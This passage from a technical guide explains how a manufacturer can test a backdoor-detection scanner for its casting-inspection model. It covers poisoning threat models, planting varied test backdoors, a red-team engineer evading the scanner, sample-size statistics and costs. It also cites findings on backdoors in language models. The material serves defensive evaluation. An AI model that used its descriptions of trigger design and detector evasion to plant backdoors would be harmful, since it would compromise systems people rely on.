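An attacker therefore needed 2.5 to 5.3 times as much poison, and the company lost 1.3 to 3.3 points of accuracy. The new settings also made four more realistic backdoors on CIFAR-10 about three times as hard to plant. But raising the resistance point about ninefold lowered accuracy by 15 points, and raising it a hundredfold lowered accuracy by 42.

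The method works because some settings discourage a model from learning patterns that appear in only a few examples. Adding random errors to the labels during training is one way to do this. These settings also make the model less accurate on rare but genuine examples. When Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov removed 90% of the cat images from CIFAR-10, the resistant settings lowered the model's accuracy on the cat images that remained.

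This matters to the manufacturer because only 400 of its photographs show cracks. Settings that stop the model from learning a mark on 30 castings could also stop it from learning an uncommon type of crack. The manufacturer tries the resistant settings, finds that the model misses more cracked castings, and goes back to its old settings.

### What the audit leaves out

The audit measures poisoning through the training data, so it does not cover a base model that already contains a backdoor. It also relies on the argument that large triggers are pointless because an attacker could fool an unpoisoned model with a large patch instead. That argument is weaker for this manufacturer, because a supplier may not know how to design such a patch but can easily change the lights in its photography booth. A colour cast over the whole photograph might work as a trigger with fewer than 30 poisoned images.

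Auditing only a small part of the data to save time can lead a company to overestimate how much poisoned data an attacker needs. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that 250 poisoned documents were enough to backdoor language models of every size tested. In fine-tuning, 50 to 90 poisoned examples were enough whether the dataset had 1,000 examples or 100,000. Suppose the manufacturer audited 6,000 photographs and found that 30 poisoned ones were enough. It might conclude that an attacker needs to poison 0.5% of the data, or 300 of the full 60,000 photographs, even though 30 might still be enough. The evidence comes from language models, but it is a good reason to run the audit on the full dataset.

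### Choosing and planting test backdoors

To test a detector, the manufacturer first writes down who could alter what.

| Who | What they could alter | Photographs supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier A | Photographs and labels | 30,000 |
| Supplier B | Photographs and labels | 20,000 |
| Supplier C | Photographs only, because the manufacturer's inspectors label them | 10,000 |
| Publisher of the base model | All the original parameters | None |

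Without the last row, the manufacturer might have bought a filter for training images and overlooked the kind of backdoor that Gu and colleagues transferred from a model for American road signs to one for Swedish signs. It chooses a trigger inversion scanner instead, because a backdoor from any of these four sources would end up in the finished model.

A colleague who will not be adjusting the scanner then plants four kinds of backdoor in copies of the pipeline:

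- a small mark on the casting, with wrong labels
- a small mark on the casting, with correct labels, as supplier C would have to do it
- a colour cast over the whole photograph, with wrong labels
- a small mark that the base model already responds to before fine-tuning.

Testing several kinds of attack would have shown how badly spectral signatures did against one clean-label attack. The attacks should also differ in where they are hard to detect. Abad and colleagues note that some triggers are invisible in the image but stand out in the network's representations, while others do the opposite. Only 9 of the 183 papers they reviewed measured how well the attacks were hidden.

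A company should also test simple attacks. In the same review's experiments on CIFAR-100, a defence called compatibility clustering let through 93.8% of images with the simple BadNets trigger. A company that tested only sophisticated attacks would have missed this failure.

The colleague varies the marks, their positions and the amount of poison, including amounts that barely work. Qi and colleagues' adaptive attacks were much harder to detect with 150 poisoned images than with 1,000. The manufacturer counts a backdoor if it works on at least half of the marked castings. TrojAI usually counted only near-perfect backdoors, and some TrojAI detectors dropped to little better than guessing on weaker ones. The manufacturer could have missed a drop like that if it had also counted only near-perfect backdoors.

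These backdoors are harmless only if they stay in the laboratory, so the colleague uses marks that never appear on real castings and stores the models where the assembly line's software cannot load them.

### Hidden kinds and a fixed threshold

The engineer who adjusts the scanner receives 20 practice models, some clean and some with wrongly labelled marks. The colleague does not tell the engineer about the other kinds of backdoor. Four TrojAI teams reached an AUC of 1.00 on language models, but every submitted detector scored below 0.6 after the organisers changed the backdoors. A company that tested only the kinds its engineers had prepared for would have missed that drop.

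According to Reese and colleagues, TrojAI kept its test models hidden partly to stop people solving the problem by inspecting them, which would not have tested the automatic detector. This caused some practical trouble because research code is often written to run under its author's supervision, so the organisers offered a small separate test for finding software faults. The manufacturer can use its practice models to find such faults and save the hidden ones for a single final test, because an engineer who could see the results and try again would gradually become familiar with the hidden kinds.

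The engineer also has to set the alarm threshold before the final test. The manufacturer trains 40 clean models and uses the highest score among them as the threshold. If the next clean model comes from the same process, it has a 1 in 41 chance, or about 2.4%, of exceeding the threshold. Setting the threshold in advance would have exposed the problem in Lelle's study of downloaded adapters, where a threshold chosen for models of one size did not work for models of another.

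### Testing the model that will run on the cameras

The colleague scans the models after fine-tuning and compression. Neural Cleanse stopped detecting Pandey and Ye's backdoors after 8-bit compression, and a company that scanned only the full-precision model would have missed this. The manufacturer stores the rounded parameters as ordinary numbers so that the scanner can search them, and checks that this copy gives the same answers as the model on the cameras.

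Fine-tuning can also change the result. Souly and colleagues planted backdoors in a language model by mixing poison into its training data in three ways. All three backdoors worked almost perfectly at first, but they weakened at different rates when training continued on clean data. The manufacturer therefore plants backdoors in the base model in different ways and measures attack success after fine-tuning.

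The final test also needs clean models to measure false alarms. The colleague trains 59 new ones, varying the random starting point and the length of training, because detectors can be sensitive to such settings. Khilar's method flagged two clean models just because they were trained more slowly.

### Someone who has the scanner

Next, the manufacturer gives another engineer the scanner, its threshold and ten working days to get a backdoor past it. This engineer may alter supplier A's photographs and labels but not the training process, which supplier A could not alter either. A test like this would have exposed SPECTRE's fall from at least 96% to 7% against an attack that Qi and colleagues designed to avoid it.

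The manufacturer records that, on the sixth day, the engineer produced a backdoor that passed the scan and worked on 64% of marked castings. This result is not a miss rate, because an engineer who finds one successful design can make as many copies as needed. If the engineer had failed, the manufacturer would have known only that one person could not produce such a backdoor in ten days.

### How many backdoors to plant

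The trade magazine Quality Digest gives a formula that factories use to decide how many items to test. If every item passes, the number needed is

**n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)**

where R is the share of items that must be good and C is the confidence required. For a detector, R is the detection rate. A detector with rate R catches n independent backdoors in a row with probability Rⁿ, and the formula finds the n at which this probability falls to 1 − C.

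Setting both R and C to 0.95 gives 58.4, so the detector must catch all of 59 planted backdoors to support a miss rate below 5% with 95% confidence. If the true miss rate were 5% or more, a perfect result would occur less than 5% of the time. Supporting a miss rate below 1% with the same confidence requires catching all of 299 backdoors.

| Backdoors planted, none missed | Miss rate supported at 95% confidence |
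|---|---|
| 10 | Below 26% |
| 20 | Below 14% |
| 59 | Below 5% |
| 299 | Below 1% |

These limits apply only to the kinds of backdoor that the company planted. They also apply to each kind separately only if the company plants enough of each. Suppose the manufacturer divided 59 backdoors about equally among three kinds and missed none. It could claim an average miss rate below 5%, but a scanner that missed one colour cast in seven, and nothing else, would meet that standard. The manufacturer therefore plants 59 of each of the three kinds that use poisoned photographs. (To be 95% confident that all three limits hold at once, it would need 80 of each.)

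A good detector can easily fail this test. If its true miss rate is 1%, it has only a 55% chance of catching all 59 backdoors. The company should therefore decide in advance whether to allow a miss. With 93 backdoors, it can allow one miss and still support a miss rate below 5%, and the same detector would pass 76% of the time. If the detector misses one of 59, the company can't then add more backdoors until the result looks acceptable, because that gives a poor detector extra chances to pass.

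Repeated runs are also necessary to show how much results vary. Abad and colleagues found wide swings in attack success when they repeated an experiment, which a single run would have hidden. Trigger inversion can also give different results from different random starting points. The manufacturer therefore scans some models five times to see whether the verdict changes, but it does not count the five scans as five backdoors. Similarly, testing 59 models with the same mark would support a claim about only that mark.

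### What the test costs

The main cost is training the models:

| Purpose | Training runs |
|---|---|
| Audit of the pipeline | 27 |
| Practice models | 20 |
| Clean models for setting the threshold | 40 |
| Clean models for the final test | 59 |
| Three kinds of backdoor, 59 of each | 177 |
| 20 backdoored base models, each trained twice | 40 |
| **Total** | **363** |

If each run takes half an hour on one graphics processor, the total is about 182 hours, or a little over a week. Planting 299 backdoors of each of the three kinds, instead of 59, would add 15 days. These times are manageable because a small image model can be fine-tuned quickly. Training Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's ImageNet model took 170 minutes, so a single audit of 27 runs would take more than three days on one processor. For a company whose model costs $10,000 to train, training 59 backdoored models would cost $590,000.

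The budget should also allow for failed runs. Reese and colleagues report that TrojAI had 28,235 unused models, more than it used, partly because some did not meet the required standards. Scans also take time, so the manufacturer records how long each one takes on both clean and backdoored models. Abad and colleagues found that some defences ran more slowly when there was no backdoor, so timing them only on backdoored models would give too low an estimate.

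There are several ways to save money:

- **Stop early.** If the company allows no misses, it can reject a detector at the first one. A detector that misses 20% of backdoors has only about a 1% chance of surviving the first 20.
- **Reuse the models.** Several detectors can scan the same planted backdoors. A company that picks the best of them should confirm the choice on new models, because the winner may have been lucky.
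- **Continue from a saved copy.** For some of their experiments, Souly and colleagues resumed training a language model from its halfway point for a few hundred steps instead of starting again. Attack success still depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples.
- **Fine-tune from one base.** This is much cheaper than training every model from scratch, but Reese and colleagues warn that it makes backdoors easier for weight analysis to find. It is a fair test only for a company that makes its real models the same way.
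- **Plant several backdoors in one model.** This can work for a detector of live inputs, since the company can test each trigger separately. It is unsuitable for the manufacturer's scanner, which needs to find only one of the backdoors to flag the model.

Testing on a smaller model can also help rule out a detector that is too slow or has many bugs, but it is a poor basis for accepting one, since results at one size may not hold at another.

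### When to repeat the test

The manufacturer should test again if it changes the base model, a supplier, the training settings, the compression software or the scanner. Even a small change can matter. Souly and colleagues found that changing only the learning rate raised the number of poisoned examples needed from about 20 to 90. TrojAI's detectors often failed on models from a later round, even when the task was still recognising traffic signs.

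Repeating the whole test after every change would be expensive, so after a minor change the manufacturer could test the detector on just 20 newly backdoored models. This would probably reveal a large fall in the detection rate, but not a small one. Even if the detector catches all 20, those results alone support only the claim that it misses fewer than 14% of backdoors.

### How this differs from advice for researchers

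Abad and colleagues make eleven recommendations for evaluating defences, and several agree with the steps above. They recommend testing against varied attacks, both easy and hard, and including an attacker who knows the defence. They also recommend repeating runs, comparing running times with those of an undefended model, and reporting results on models without a backdoor.

Other recommendations suit researchers better than companies. Publishing source code, spreading research more evenly across the stages of training and agreeing on standard tests would improve the field, but would not show whether the manufacturer's scanner works. Testing on handwritten digits and ImageNet would not show this either. Researchers need that variety to show that a method works widely, but the manufacturer has one pipeline and would learn more from testing its scanner on another 59 castings models. Abad and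 colleagues acknowledge that a defence designed for a particular application is often more reliable in industry.

The advice on settings differs too. Abad and colleagues want researchers to use default settings or put equal effort into adjusting each method, so that the comparison is fair. A company doesn't need a fair comparison, so it can adjust its preferred detector as much as it likes, provided that the final test uses models the engineer has never seen.

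None of the eleven recommendations covers how many backdoors to plant or who should set the threshold. Averages over repeated runs are useful for comparing defences, but a company also needs an upper limit on the miss rate.

### What the manufacturer can claim

The final test gives these results:

| Models | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Small mark, wrong labels | 59 | All caught |
| Small mark, correct labels | 59 | All caught |
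| Colour cast, wrong labels | 59 | 15 caught |
| Small mark in the base model | 20 | All caught |
| Clean | 59 | 1 false alarm |

One false alarm in 59 clean models supports a false alarm rate below 8% at 95% confidence. If the manufacturer trains a new model every month, the detector would raise, on average, at most about one false alarm a year, which its engineers can investigate.

The colour cast was one of the kinds that the colleague had hidden, and the scanner missed most of these backdoors. The manufacturer could look for a second detector, but it may be simpler to photograph the castings itself when they arrive, so that no supplier controls the lighting. Until it does, its claim has to leave colour casts out:

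> "This claim covers models that the company fine-tunes from the current version of the base model, with the current settings, on photographs from suppliers A, B and C, and then compresses to 8 bits. At the threshold fixed before the test, the scanner misses fewer than 5% of backdoors planted through wrongly labelled photographs of castings with a small mark, and fewer than 5% of those planted through correctly labelled ones. It misses fewer than 14% of backdoors that came with the base model and respond to a small mark. These limits apply only to backdoors that respond to marks like those tested and work on at least half of marked castings. The scanner flags fewer than 8% of clean models. Each limit has 95% confidence. The claim does not cover colour casts, any other kind of trigger, or attackers with access to the scanner. It expires when the base model, suppliers, settings, compression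 software or scanner changes."
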